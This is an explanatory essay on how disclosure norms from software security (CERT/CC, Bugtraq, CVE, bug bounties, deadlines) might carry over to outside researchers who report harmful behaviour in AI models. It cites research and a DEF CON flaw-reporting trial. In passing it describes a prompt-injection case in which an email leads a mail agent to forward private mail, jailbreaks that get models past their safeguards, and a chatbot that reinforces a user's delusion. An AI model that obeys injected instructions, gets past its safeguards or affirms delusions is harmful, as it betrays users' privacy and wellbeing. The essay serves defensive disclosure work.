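# Disclosure norms for outside researchers who find harmful AI model behaviors

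## How software security learned to accept outside reports

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling a company, and later the public, about a weakness in the company's product. In software security, the people who do this are often academics, consultants, hobbyists or ordinary users with no tie to the company. Over more than thirty years, the industry has developed customs covering whom these outsiders should tell first, how long they should wait before publishing, what they may earn, and when they can expect to avoid legal action.

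Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models, like software companies before them, now receive reports from outside researchers, people who test a released system without working for its developer. Such a researcher may find that a chatbot manipulates its users, or gives dangerous help to anyone who phrases a request in a certain way. The customs for reporting these findings remain unsettled. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared twelve systems that take reports about AI and found them inconsistent with one another. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know about the reporting channels that OpenAI and Anthropic already run. Proposals for better customs usually start from those of software security, which developed through a long and often bad-tempered argument.

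### One bug, from discovery to fix

Suppose a programmer writing a photo viewer reserves memory for a 64-character caption but forgets to make the program check that each caption fits. A longer caption will spill into neighboring memory, and an attacker can write one that takes control of the computer of anyone who opens the picture. The missing check is a vulnerability, a weakness that someone can exploit to harm a system's confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (who can change it) or availability (whether it works at all). The company that supplies the program is the vendor. A picture altered to take advantage of the missing check is an exploit, and the correction the vendor sends to users is a patch.

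*Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, by the security engineers Christey and Wysopal (2002), divided the life of a software vulnerability into seven phases. The flaw is latent from the day the programmer writes the code. Discovery comes when an outsider notices, for example, that a very long caption crashes a viewer program. The outsider doesn't need to build a working exploit at this point, since Christey and Wysopal accepted a telling crash, caused by a long string of the letter A, as reasonable proof. In the notification phase, the outsider writes to the vendor and the vendor confirms receipt. The vendor then validates the report by reproducing the crash, and resolves it by adding the missing length check and having others test the result. At release, the patch and a description of the problem go out to the public. In the follow-up phase, anyone may examine whether the patch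 works.

Users face a different level of danger in each phase. The cryptographer Schneier (2001), in *Crypto-Gram*, graphed this danger over time and called the area under the curve the "Window of Exposure". Danger is slight while nobody knows of the bug. It rises when the first person finds it and again when someone announces it, and it jumps by orders of magnitude once somebody writes an exploit that people without skill can run. A patch reduces the danger, but never to zero, because many users do not install it. Everyone in the argument that followed wanted to make that area as small as possible. The time between telling the vendor and telling the public is called the disclosure window, and they disagreed about whether there should be one and how long it should last.

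### Private reports and public lists

In November 1988 a self-copying program, later known as the Morris worm, spread across the early internet and hit about 6,000 computers. An informal network of users and administrators dealt with it, according to the National Academies' *Computers at Risk* (1991). Some of those involved did not want to improvise again. Twelve days after the outbreak, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015), officials of DARPA, the US military's research agency, and of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University agreed to set up a standing team. DARPA (1988) announced the Computer Emergency Response Team that December, with a Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at the institute. The agency reasoned that no single organization could keep enough expertise in-house to handle every threat. In addition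 to handling emergencies, it made the team a focal point for finding and repairing vulnerabilities.

CERT/CC became a clearinghouse for bug reports. People sent it the bugs they had found, and it verified them, alerted the vendors and published the details once a fix was ready. Schneier complained that this put no pressure on vendors, because a vendor could avoid publication by never writing a fix. Many bugs stayed open for years. Some vendors also threatened researchers who wanted to go public, or ran smear campaigns against those who did.

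The Bugtraq mailing list let people discuss security holes without going through vendors or CERT/CC. The oldest messages in the Bugtraq (1993) archive date from November 16 of that year and include discussion of a CERT advisory and of a hole in xterm, a Unix terminal program. In *Message from the moderator*, the list's founder, Chasin (1995), reminded subscribers that it existed for detailed discussion of security holes, including how to exploit and fix them. In *Welcome to Bugtraq*, a later moderator, Aleph One (1996), invited members to post exploit programs, patches and their experiences of dealing with vendors.

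This practice of publishing everything at once is called full disclosure. It gave vendors a reason to hurry, because the computer press picked up what appeared on the lists. It also benefited the people who posted, years before vendors commonly paid for reports. In *Wearing Many Hats*, Goerzen and Coleman trace how hackers of the 1990s turned themselves into employable security experts, partly by negotiating full-disclosure practices.

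CERT/CC eventually moved toward its critics' position. Under a policy that took effect on October 9, 2000, CERT/CC (2000) committed to publishing every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. It allowed exceptions, for example when attackers were already using the bug. Vendors still got private notice but could no longer delay publication by doing nothing. CERT/CC keeps the 45-day period in its current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* and also promises to credit the reporter.

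### The "information anarchy" quarrel

The argument reached a critical point in the autumn of 2001, after five computer worms (Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda) had done damage around the world. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001), the manager of Microsoft's security response center, blamed the security community for arming the worms' writers. Culp used "information anarchy" to mean deliberately publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting a bug, without regard to who might use them. All five worms exploited bugs for which such instructions were circulating, and some reused the published code down to the file names.

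Culp then answered the usual arguments for full disclosure. Administrators can install a patch without knowing how the exploit works, Culp argued, just as people take aspirin without knowing what causes a headache. Publicity had not persuaded users to protect themselves either, since vendors had released fixes for these bugs as much as a year before the worms struck and few people had installed them. Culp also warned that pressure on vendors would backfire, because if open discussion of bugs always led to attacks, vendors would look for other ways to protect their customers.

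Schneier replied in November that publishing a vulnerability does not create it. The researcher who announces one is not always the first to have found it, so silence may protect only the attackers who already know. He also argued that reports need detail because vendors dismiss vague ones as unreal and purely scientific ones as theoretical. He accused Microsoft of belittling bugs until someone demonstrated them with working code. Such code also lets outsiders check that a patch does what the vendor claims.

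Neither man offered a measurement, and both had interests at stake. Culp worked for a vendor that the worms had embarrassed, and Schneier was an executive of a security company. Culp's evidence supports the narrow claim that published exploits made the attackers' work easier, which Schneier conceded. It is weaker as a case against pressure on vendors, because they had already released patches for these bugs and the failure was in installing them. Schneier claimed that full disclosure had turned an industry that ignored security into one that fixed bugs quickly, but he was relying on his memory as a practitioner of roughly the previous eight years. His claim is plausible, but other things also changed in those years, including the number of people and businesses online.

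Culp and Schneier agreed on more than their language suggests. Culp wrote that most researchers already told the vendor first and waited for the patch before publishing which products were affected and how users could protect themselves. Schneier also favored advance notice, and called it irresponsible and possibly criminal to distribute easy-to-use exploits. They disagreed about what should happen when the vendor is slow and how much technical detail should eventually be published. Schneier wanted the researcher to set a publication date a few weeks away and keep to it.

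### From "responsible" to "coordinated"

Christey and Wysopal tried to put the common ground in writing in a February 2002 draft that gave duties to both reporters and vendors. The reporter should make a reasonable effort to confirm that the bug is real, repeatable and new. The vendor must make reporting as easy as possible and must accept reports from people who are not its customers, because a reporter who can't easily report to the vendor is more likely to skip it and go public. They submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. eWeek's *Security Proposal in Jeopardy* reported that they withdrew it the following month, after the people in charge of the task force's security work decided that rules of conduct were outside its mission.

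Supporters of full disclosure had begun to think that Bugtraq was becoming less committed to it. The announcement of a rival list, *New security mailing list.. full-disclosure* (2002), invited anyone who felt that Bugtraq had changed "for the worse" to join an unmoderated alternative. Full disclosure still has supporters. When a security researcher relaunched Bugtraq at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2026, Bugtraq (2026) quoted the conference's founder, Jeff Moss, in support: "I believe the bug belongs to the finder". Something similar happens with AI. Longpre and colleagues observe that people post many jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards should refuse) straight to social media.

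For most of the 2000s the usual name for the middle way was "responsible disclosure". In July 2010 Microsoft dropped the phrase in *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, saying that the endless debate over it got in the way of cooperation, and described responsibility as something that finders and vendors share. Under coordinated disclosure, a finder reports privately to the vendor, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC that passes the report on, and gives the vendor the chance to offer a tested fix before publishing details. If attacks are already under way, the finder may publish earlier, with the two sides working together as closely as they can. Microsoft said that this was no great departure from the old practice, and its definition sets no deadline. The change in tone still mattered, because nine years after one of its own managers had written of anarchy, Microsoft was describing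 outside researchers as fellow defenders.

The terms "responsible disclosure" and "coordinated disclosure" are still used inconsistently. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* calls disclosure "responsible" when the reporter sets the timeline and "coordinated" when the reporter and vendor negotiate it. "Coordinated disclosure" is now commonly used for both, meaning that the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or after an agreed or announced deadline.

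### From custom to institution

While people argued over when to disclose bugs, others built a shared naming system that any disclosure policy would need. In the late 1990s each database and scanning tool had its own names for bugs, so a customer with two tools could not easily tell whether both had found the same one. David Mann and Steven Christey proposed a common list in January 1999. According to the CVE Program's *History*, the list, called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), opened to the public that September with 321 entries. Each entry had an identifier, a short description and a reference to further information.

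For the CVE Program's first seventeen years, the nonprofit MITRE Corporation assigned nearly all the identifiers itself, but the work grew beyond what it could handle. According to the program's *25th Anniversary Report* (2024), outside organizations, many of them vendors, took over numbering bugs in their own fields from October 2016. Published records rose from 6,457 in 2016 to 28,961 in 2023. By September 2024 the program, sponsored by a US government agency, had 408 numbering organizations in 40 countries. This arrangement puts vendors in charge of recording flaws in their own products, a weakness that the option to appeal to MITRE partly offsets.

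Two international standards cover how vendors handle vulnerability reports. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports and publishing advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the internal work in between, from checking a report to releasing the fix. Vendors that follow such guidance publish a disclosure policy, which states what outsiders may test, how they should report, and what the vendor promises in return.

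A bug bounty is a program that pays outsiders for valid reports. HackerOne, founded in 2012, built a business running these programs for other companies. By March 2016, according to the careers site Vault, it had brokered fixes for more than 19,100 bugs and payments of more than $6.4 million. That same year, the US Department of Defense tried a bug bounty on its own websites, called Hack the Pentagon, which invited outsiders to look for vulnerabilities within limits the department set.

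Governments then began to write the practice into guidance and law. When CERT/CC published its guide to coordinated disclosure in 2017, CyberScoop noted that a group convened by a Commerce Department agency had already published one, and that the Justice Department had issued legal guidelines for organizations that wanted to set up a reporting program. In 2020 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ordered US civilian agencies to publish disclosure policies. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) lists that order alongside similar duties for many federal contractors, guidance for makers of medical devices, and two European Union laws, one for operators of critical infrastructure and one for software manufacturers. Some rules are detailed; one collected in HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* requires suppliers to keep a secure channel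 solely for vulnerability reports and to open it to third parties as well as customers.

### Timing, incentive and protection

Software security ended up with a norm about timing, an incentive to report, and some protection from punishment. Different people developed these separately and at different times. The timing norm was recognizable by 2000, when CERT/CC adopted its deadline. Two years later, Christey and Wysopal wrote that reporters were "seldom compensated". The motives they listed included altruism, fame, marketing, curiosity, a wish to pressure an unresponsive vendor into acting, and malice. A market in bounties developed roughly a decade later.

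Legal protection for researchers also lagged. In 2001, Niels Ferguson found a flaw in Intel's system for encrypting digital video but, according to Schneier, withheld publication for fear of prosecution under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US copyright law. Intel called the break theoretical and maintained that the system was secure, and customers could not judge who was right. Neither a publication deadline nor a bounty would have removed the fear of prosecution. The disclosure process itself helped, since, as Cattell and colleagues point out, following it helps researchers demonstrate good faith and avoid legal conflict. Some vendors also promised in their policies not to take legal action against good-faith research, a promise known as a legal safe harbor.

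An organization can adopt one part of a disclosure policy without the others. A vendor may pay researchers well but forbid publication indefinitely, and a public agency may promise not to sue but pay nothing. Similarly, an AI developer that opens a bug bounty has decided how to reward the reports it covers, but may not have decided when researchers can publish or whether it will promise not to sue them.

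### A line of code and a learned model

A general-purpose AI model, one that handles requests on almost any subject, makes nearly every phase of this process harder. In the photo viewer, the fault is in a particular line of code, the same caption crashes the program the same way each time, and the outsider has a copy to test. A model's behavior comes from training on large amounts of data, so there is usually no faulty line to find, and the same request may produce a harmful answer on one run and a harmless one on the next. Everyone also expects a learned system to make some mistakes. In an example from Cattell and colleagues, a report that a spam filter missed one email is of little use, but a report of an easy, repeatable way past the filter is valuable. Fixing a model may mean retraining it, changing its design or redefining its purpose, none of which is as quick to check as a patch. Some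 developers release models for anyone to download, but most consumers reach a model through an account on the developer's servers, where they cannot see which version is answering. Longpre and colleagues note that a single name, Anthropic's Claude, covers several model families, versions and modes, which people reach through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. The developer can change the model overnight, so that the outsider can no longer reproduce the finding, and can also close the outsider's account.

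## When a model's behavior counts as a reportable flaw

The photo viewer was clearly faulty, because no vendor wants a long caption to crash its program. It is harder to say whether a chatbot is faulty when it agrees too readily with a troubled user, or when it gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand tries. An outside researcher needs to decide whether a behavior is a flaw before writing a report, since developers accept reports of some kinds of problems and reject others.

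### Vulnerability, flaw, hazard and incident

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) govern which software problems receive an identifier. They define vulnerabilities to include both exploitable weaknesses and anything that lets someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy".

Longpre and colleagues define a flaw in similar words but do not limit it to security. They include any circumstance or behavior that makes it possible to break a written or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects of using an AI system. A flaw need not involve an attacker or have hurt anyone yet. An incident is a real-world event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation, and a hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers speak of hazards, such as an icy step. Security professionals usually speak of vulnerabilities,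 such as a broken lock, which may also lead to incidents, and they have an attacker in mind.

A single finding can fall under several of these terms. For example, an AI agent, a model that can act on a user's behalf, may have access to the user's mailbox. If a stranger emails the user instructions meant for the agent, the agent may follow them and forward private mail to the stranger. Security specialists call this prompt injection. It is a vulnerability in the ordinary sense because an outsider has breached the user's confidentiality, and the CVE rules do not let anyone refuse an identifier solely because the technology is AI. A researcher who demonstrates the problem on a test mailbox has also found a flaw and a hazard, and it becomes an incident once a real user's mail leaks.

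Suppose a user jailbreaks a chatbot and obtains instructions it should have refused to give, with no effect on anyone else's account. The model broke the developer's policy, so this is a flaw, and it is also a hazard if the instructions could help the user hurt someone. People disagree about whether it is a vulnerability as well. Under the CVE rules, getting past "inherently imperfect detection" should not normally count, unless the detection method is fundamentally ineffective or badly implemented. A safeguard that estimates how dangerous a request looks is imperfect in this way. But the rules also favor assigning an identifier when a reasonable effort has not produced a clear decision. OpenAI (2025), which assigns identifiers for its own products, excludes jailbreaks, policy bypasses and hallucinations (confident false statements) from that process and asks people to report them elsewhere.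 NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends a similar position on the grounds that such failures look like vulnerabilities but do not fit the CVE definition.

A user tells a chatbot that the neighbors are broadcasting the user's thoughts, and over several weeks the chatbot agrees and adds details. This is a behavioral flaw, meaning a flaw in what a model says or does, if the developer has a stated or implied policy against such replies. It is not a vulnerability, because there is no attacker and no breached system. The flaw is a hazard from the first reply that agrees with the user, and it becomes an incident when the user comes to harm.

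The hardest case to detect is a biased classifier that is accurate on average. For example, a model that sorts job applications might be right 95% of the time overall, but 96% of the time for a majority group that makes up nine in ten applicants and 86% of the time for everyone else. The smaller group then faces an error rate of 14% instead of 4%, with little effect on the overall figure. A rejected applicant can't tell from one letter whether the model is biased or made an ordinary mistake. If the developer claimed that the model treats groups equally, this bias is a flaw, but researchers can find it only by counting errors across many decisions.

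### Why a single bad answer proves little

Cattell and colleagues define a flaw more narrowly, as unexpected behavior outside "the defined intent and scope of the model design". In the case of the delusion, the difference matters if the developer has published nothing about such conversations. A researcher using Longpre and colleagues' definition can still appeal to an implied policy, since few people would accept a product that worsens a customer's illness, but one using the narrower definition has to find a published statement that the model's behavior contradicts.

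Cattell and colleagues want such a statement because people expect a learned model to make ordinary mistakes, like those of the spam filter in their example. They argue that even thousands of missed emails may change little about how the developer works. Other outputs are so serious that a developer cannot tolerate them even once. Failures between these extremes should be judged by how often they happen and how often the developer said they would.

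A report therefore needs a baseline, which Cattell and colleagues divide into intent and scope. Intent is the model's stated purpose, its audience and its expected performance. Scope is the range of inputs and uses that the developer considers valid, together with the model's known limitations. Disclosure policies use "scope" to mean the systems and kinds of flaw on which a developer accepts reports, so this section refers to a model's "stated limits" instead.

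A report also needs evidence that the researcher did not select only the failures. Someone who runs a thousand prompts and submits the five worst answers has shown that failures exist but not how common they are. Cattell and colleagues give the example of the models Facebook uses to enforce its rules on hate speech and harassment. A critic can assemble a damning collection of errors from a moderation system that is working as intended. The company can also reject a sound report by replying that the system is within its normal error rate, which an outsider cannot check.

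The argument is convincing for the job-application model, where someone can count errors against a right answer. It helps less with the most serious outputs. Cattell and colleagues accept that one example is enough when an output is intolerable, but they leave the choice of which outputs are intolerable to case-by-case judgment, and that is often what the researcher and the developer disagree about.

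### The arithmetic of rare behavior

If a model misbehaves with probability p each time it gets a certain kind of request, and the tries are independent, the chance that it behaves well n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a researcher who tries 100 times has only a 9.5% chance of seeing a failure. The chance rises to 63% after 1,000 tries and 95% after about 3,000. As a rule of thumb, the number of tries needed for a 95% chance is three divided by the failure rate.

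A flaw that appears in one of every 1,000 relevant conversations produces about 1,000 failures across a million of them. The developer of a popular chatbot may therefore have a thousand affected users while most outsiders who test it a few hundred times find nothing wrong. The developer's own checks can miss the behavior too. If an employee reruns the reported request 100 times, there is about a 90% chance that the failure won't appear, even though the report is correct. OpenAI requires the behavior in some bounty reports to recur at least half the time, which would exclude a flaw like this.

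A single failure does not show how common the failure is. One failure in 3,000 tries is consistent, at 95% confidence, with any rate from about 1 in 120,000 to about 1 in 540. A published baseline helps because the researcher can test results against it. If the developer has stated that the behavior occurs at most once in 10,000 conversations, the chance of seeing at least three failures in 3,000 tries is no more than about 0.4%, and a researcher who saw three could fairly say that the developer's figure is wrong. Without a published figure, the same three failures would show only that the model sometimes fails.

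The formula assumes that the rate stays constant and that the test requests resemble real ones, but either assumption may be wrong. A developer may update the model during the test. A tendency to encourage delusions may rarely appear with most users but often with the few who are ill, and an average over all conversations would then hide it, much as the 95% accuracy figure hides the bias against some job applicants.

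Some outside testers already publish rates instead of striking examples. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists results for 78 model releases. In November 2026 it put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons would succeed at 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures describe deliberate attacks and do not indicate how either model treats ordinary users, but they let readers compare models on the same test, which a screenshot of one bad answer cannot do.

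### Four remedies and their weak points

Cattell and colleagues propose that developers give reporters a baseline by extending their model cards, the documents that describe a model's intended uses and measured performance. An extended card would include a mission statement and as many precise measures as possible. In one of their examples, the maker of a malware detector commits to error rates on each large customer's data, so that a good average can't hide poor results for one customer. The card would also list problems the developer does not expect to fix within a year. It would cover the whole system, including any filters around the model, so hate speech would be reportable if the developer had said a filter blocks it.

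The weakness of judging a model against its card is that the developer writes the card, and can narrow what counts as a reportable flaw by promising little or by listing problems as known. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that cards have no standard format, and they contrast Meta's extensive card for Llama 2 with one from the French developer Mistral that was too sparse for their process. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) make the broader complaint that testers concentrate on faults in individual models and miss the harms that arise when models, users and surroundings interact. Some of these harms originate in the decision to use AI for a task at all. A card for the whole system addresses part of this complaint, but its writers cannot set limits on harms they have not imagined. Majumdar and colleagues want the people planning a system to state what it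 must never do. Such a list would give researchers more grounds for a report than a description of what the model is for.

General-purpose models have too many uses for any card to list. Cattell and colleagues therefore propose a "common use" clause, under which a use is added to the card once enough people use the model that way, and flaws in it become reportable. Reviews would take place every three or six months. They don't set the threshold, which could be a percentage of users or a number of deployments, and in most cases only the developer has the data to say whether a use has passed it. When a report concerns a use outside the card, the reviewers would decide whether that use is common before assessing how severe the harm is, so they may never assess harm to people experiencing delusions if those people make up too small a share of users.

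If the developer rejects a report, the researcher could appeal to an independent panel. Cattell and colleagues point to precedents in software security, including MITRE's role in CVE disputes and the mediation that HackerOne offers. The panel could examine the developer's confidential data and settle the matter without a public fight. This would help when a company answers every report with an error rate that nobody else can verify. But a researcher may lose because of evidence that is kept secret, and has to trust whoever chose the panel's members. Some disputes will be more about values than data. Cattell and colleagues give an example in which a developer describes its model as politically neutral, but one political group breaks another of the developer's rules far more often than its rivals do.

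Finally, Cattell and colleagues would have software verify reports. The researcher would submit sample inputs together with outputs that the model should not produce, and the system would rerun the inputs, add them to the developer's tests and repeat the check on later versions. This works best when a computer can recognize a bad answer. It would work poorly for a delusion that a chatbot reinforces over several weeks, because no single question and answer contains the fault. Cattell and colleagues also suggest adding reported cases to the training data. A model trained on those exact cases may pass the repeat test but still fail on similar ones, so the developer would need to keep some examples out of training. Gray Swan similarly keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data.

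### A public trial at DEF CON

Two of the three people who proposed this framework helped test it at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024. In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) describe how 495 participants spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and in WildGuard, a filter that screens its requests and answers. The participants submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. Each report had to show that the problem was significant, supported by evidence, and contrary to the model card. Software logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide attempts in which the model behaved well.

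A panel from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety organization that worked on OLMo's safety program, judged the reports. It sent most of them back at the first check, most often because a participant had demonstrated a known type of failure once without showing that it was systematic. During the first day, the panel introduced two levels of payment: $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. Participants then began mass-producing jailbreaks for the smaller sum, and by the end of the day the panel had stopped paying $50 for them.

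The early rejections and the change of rules frustrated one security engineer. After several talks with the panel, he learned to build a systematic case, won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus, and left with $2,350 in total. McGregor and colleagues believe that he would have given up without the small early payments. They recommend that developers aim for systematic evidence but keep a limited reward for single examples. Their judgment rests largely on one man's experience over a weekend, but it fits the general pattern of the event, in which people used to finding security bugs could learn to produce statistical evidence if someone explained what was missing.

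The trial supported having a card cover the whole system. While processing reports, the panel discovered that the organizers had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, the system asked OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of refusing directly. This setup made jailbreaks easier, and a card for either component alone would not have revealed it.

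The logs were valuable, but the automatic scoring tools confused people more than they helped, and McGregor and colleagues concluded that the most useful addition would be a way for participants to label answers by hand. Even people found harm difficult to judge, because it could depend on why the user wanted the information or on the laws and customs of the user's country. The panel treated each of the 200 reports as a small peer review and consulted legal experts on some of them. A developer with millions of users would need far more staff, or a way to screen out weak reports, such as the reputation scores that bounty platforms keep on their members.

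Another participant, a policy researcher, noticed that the card could be read as supporting legal advice and showed that OLMo readily gave it, sometimes with invented facts. The panel amended the card to exclude legal advice. McGregor and colleagues argue that this makes harm much less likely among responsible users, and they mention lawyers who had filed court papers citing cases that chatbots had made up. But the edit did not change the model or help people who never read model cards. If a flaw is defined as a contradiction between a model and its documentation, a developer can remove it by rewriting the documentation.

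The organizers also made the test easier than real life by deliberately writing unachievable claims into the card, which gave participants plenty to contradict. A company would have good reason to make more careful claims. Although Cattell and colleagues had planned for independent experts to settle disputes, the panel came from OLMo's own safety program, with volunteers to argue the participants' side. The event showed that outsiders can report flaws this way when a developer is eager to hear from them, but it did not test what an independent panel could do when the developer is not eager.

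### What companies accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, including companies that build products on other developers' models. They found no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities at 36% of the vendors, and only 18% (48 companies) mentioned AI risks. Among companies that provide models, about half mentioned AI vulnerabilities and only 8% had no channel.

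Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three groups. The 46 "proactive" companies explain how to report AI problems, although eight of these, including OpenAI at the time, accepted reports only through a separate channel that paid nothing. The 115 "silent" companies have a way to report vulnerabilities but have not updated their policies for AI. Of the 103 "restrictive" companies, 96 have no reporting channel and seven explicitly refuse AI reports. A company with a silent policy may still act on AI reports. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, does not mention AI vulnerabilities in its policy but has fixed a prompt injection flaw that allowed an attacker to run code.

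Where policies do mention particular AI problems, they tend to accept the ones that resemble ordinary security bugs. Piao and colleagues counted how often policies placed each type in or out of scope:

| Type of problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Getting around authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Extracting a copy of the model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
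| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small, come from public policies collected up to August 2025, and leave out private bounty programs. Still, companies would clearly treat the four cases differently. Most companies that mention attacks like the hijacking of the mail agent would accept a report of it, while the jailbreak would usually fall outside the rules. The encouraged delusion and the biased classifier would at best count as harmful output, on which companies are divided. Even a careful reader of the rules may be unsure where to report a flaw, since Longpre and colleagues found that Google's AI bounty defined four categories of prompt attack but accepted only three.

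Many of the AI failures that reach the public are of kinds that companies exclude from their policies. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation another 15%, yet only 5% of the vendors accepted reports on content safety of this kind. The comparison is biased because the database relies heavily on news coverage, and journalists notice an offensive chatbot more easily than a security hole that a company quietly fixes. The figures therefore can't establish that content problems do more damage than security bugs, but they show that companies have left a well-documented kind of harm outside their main reporting channels.

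### Testing the reasons for exclusion

Piao and colleagues also recorded why companies rule AI problems out. Eight said that the problems had no demonstrable impact, seven that the model was behaving as expected, five that nobody could reproduce the behavior reliably, four that the risk was low, and two that they could not patch the problem. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible.

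The point about the user's own session addresses the risk to other people's data but not what the user may do with the answer afterward. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* recounts how, in June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's model Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon reportedly got past its safeguards and had it find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Anthropic suspended the model worldwide because it could not verify users' nationalities. The company's own tests then indicated that several weaker models could do the same things, so the jailbreak may have added little real danger. Still, the help a model gives in a session can affect outsiders, whoever owns the account. The point also assumes that the user is the attacker, but in the delusion case the user is the victim, and the harm stays within the user's own session.

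The same episode bears on the claim that companies can't fix jailbreaks. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller model that watches for dangerous exchanges, and a US government testing center confirmed that it blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 was back in service within weeks. However, the new classifier meant that more harmless requests were blocked than before, and the fix was incomplete. If each attempt had an independent 1-in-100 chance of success, an attacker would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of getting through. Google is still right about jailbreaks as a class. Resilient Cyber describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every possible jailbreak. That is a reason not to promise a complete fix, but a poor reason to refuse reports of individual techniques. Under the CVE Program's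 rules, a software vulnerability should receive an identifier whether or not a patch exists.

Companies have a better case for asking that a behavior be reproducible, since they would otherwise have to take strangers' word for it. But requiring a failure to occur on most tries is too strict. A developer can check a log of 3,000 attempts with three failures, and can usually afford to repeat the test more easily than the researcher could afford to run it.

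A failure may still be a reportable flaw even if the developer expected it. For example, a developer may expect its chatbot to invent some legal cases, but the lawyers who relied on those cases evidently did not. The developer could fairly reply that the model was performing as described if it had published the error rate and warned against relying on the chatbot for case law. If it had done neither, it could say only that the failure did not surprise it. Piao and colleagues offer companies a stronger defense when they observe that nobody expects the makers of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the grammar of abusive messages. This comparison holds for a chatbot that polishes a user's own insults, but it is less persuasive when the model supplies the harmful content itself.

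Claims of low risk or no impact depend on a way to measure severity. In software, the usual measure is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a bug from 0 to 10. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic acknowledged that nothing comparable existed for jailbreaks. It proposed to score them on how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic was working on the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had proposed a CVSS-style rating system by November.

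Resilient Cyber's author, a founding member of a rival scoring project, objects that companies should not own the scale on which others judge their products. The newsletter also points out that the same jailbreak is far more serious in a model that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot, a difference the four criteria do not capture. The criteria are also limited by their purpose, which is to measure how much a jailbreak helps an attacker. A chatbot that reinforces a user's delusion gives that user no new capability, so it would score near zero for capability gain however many people it harmed.

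## When to publish a finding, and how much of it

A researcher with solid evidence of a serious flaw still has to decide when to publish and how much to reveal. The usual compromise in software is a fixed disclosure window. Whether a window of the same length makes sense for AI depends on the flaw.

### The reasoning behind a deadline

Waiting makes sense if the vendor can repair the flaw and publishing sooner would help attackers more than users. A deadline also makes sense, because someone else may find the same flaw in the meantime and a vendor may work faster if it knows when the public will find out.

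The conclusion changes if any of these assumptions is false. If the vendor can't repair the flaw, waiting for a repair achieves nothing. If nobody else could find the flaw, there is little hurry. If vendors ignore deadlines, publishing when a deadline expires exposes users for no gain. If publication doesn't help attackers, researchers might as well tell users immediately.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious bugs in widely used products, is the best-known defender of deadlines. Google Project Zero (2019) explained that its researchers had previously spent more than a decade letting vendors choose when to publish. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. The team now gives vendors 90 days before publishing.

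### Why a vendor left alone patches late

In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modeled how a public body such as CERT/CC decides how long to keep a flaw secret and how the vendor decides when to release a patch. A quick patch costs the vendor more, and the vendor bears only part of the losses users suffer while they wait, so it typically releases the patch later than would be best for everyone together. The public body can correct this by shortening the period of secrecy. Arora and colleagues also found that giving the vendor longer does not always produce a better patch.

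A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the threat works. Suppose finishing a patch by day t costs the vendor K/t, so halving the time doubles the cost. Users lose d each day without a patch, and the vendor bears a share s of that loss. The vendor's own cost, K/t + sdt, is lowest at t = √(K/sd). The combined cost to the vendor and its users, K/t + dt, is lowest at t = √(K/d). If the vendor bears a quarter of the losses, it takes twice as long as it should, for example 90 days instead of 45.

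Now suppose that CERT/CC promises to publish on day 45, and that publication would quadruple users' daily loss from then on. The vendor's quarter share of the new daily loss would equal the entire old daily loss, so the vendor minimizes its costs by finishing the patch on day 45. The patch and the publication then appear together, and no user faces the extra danger.

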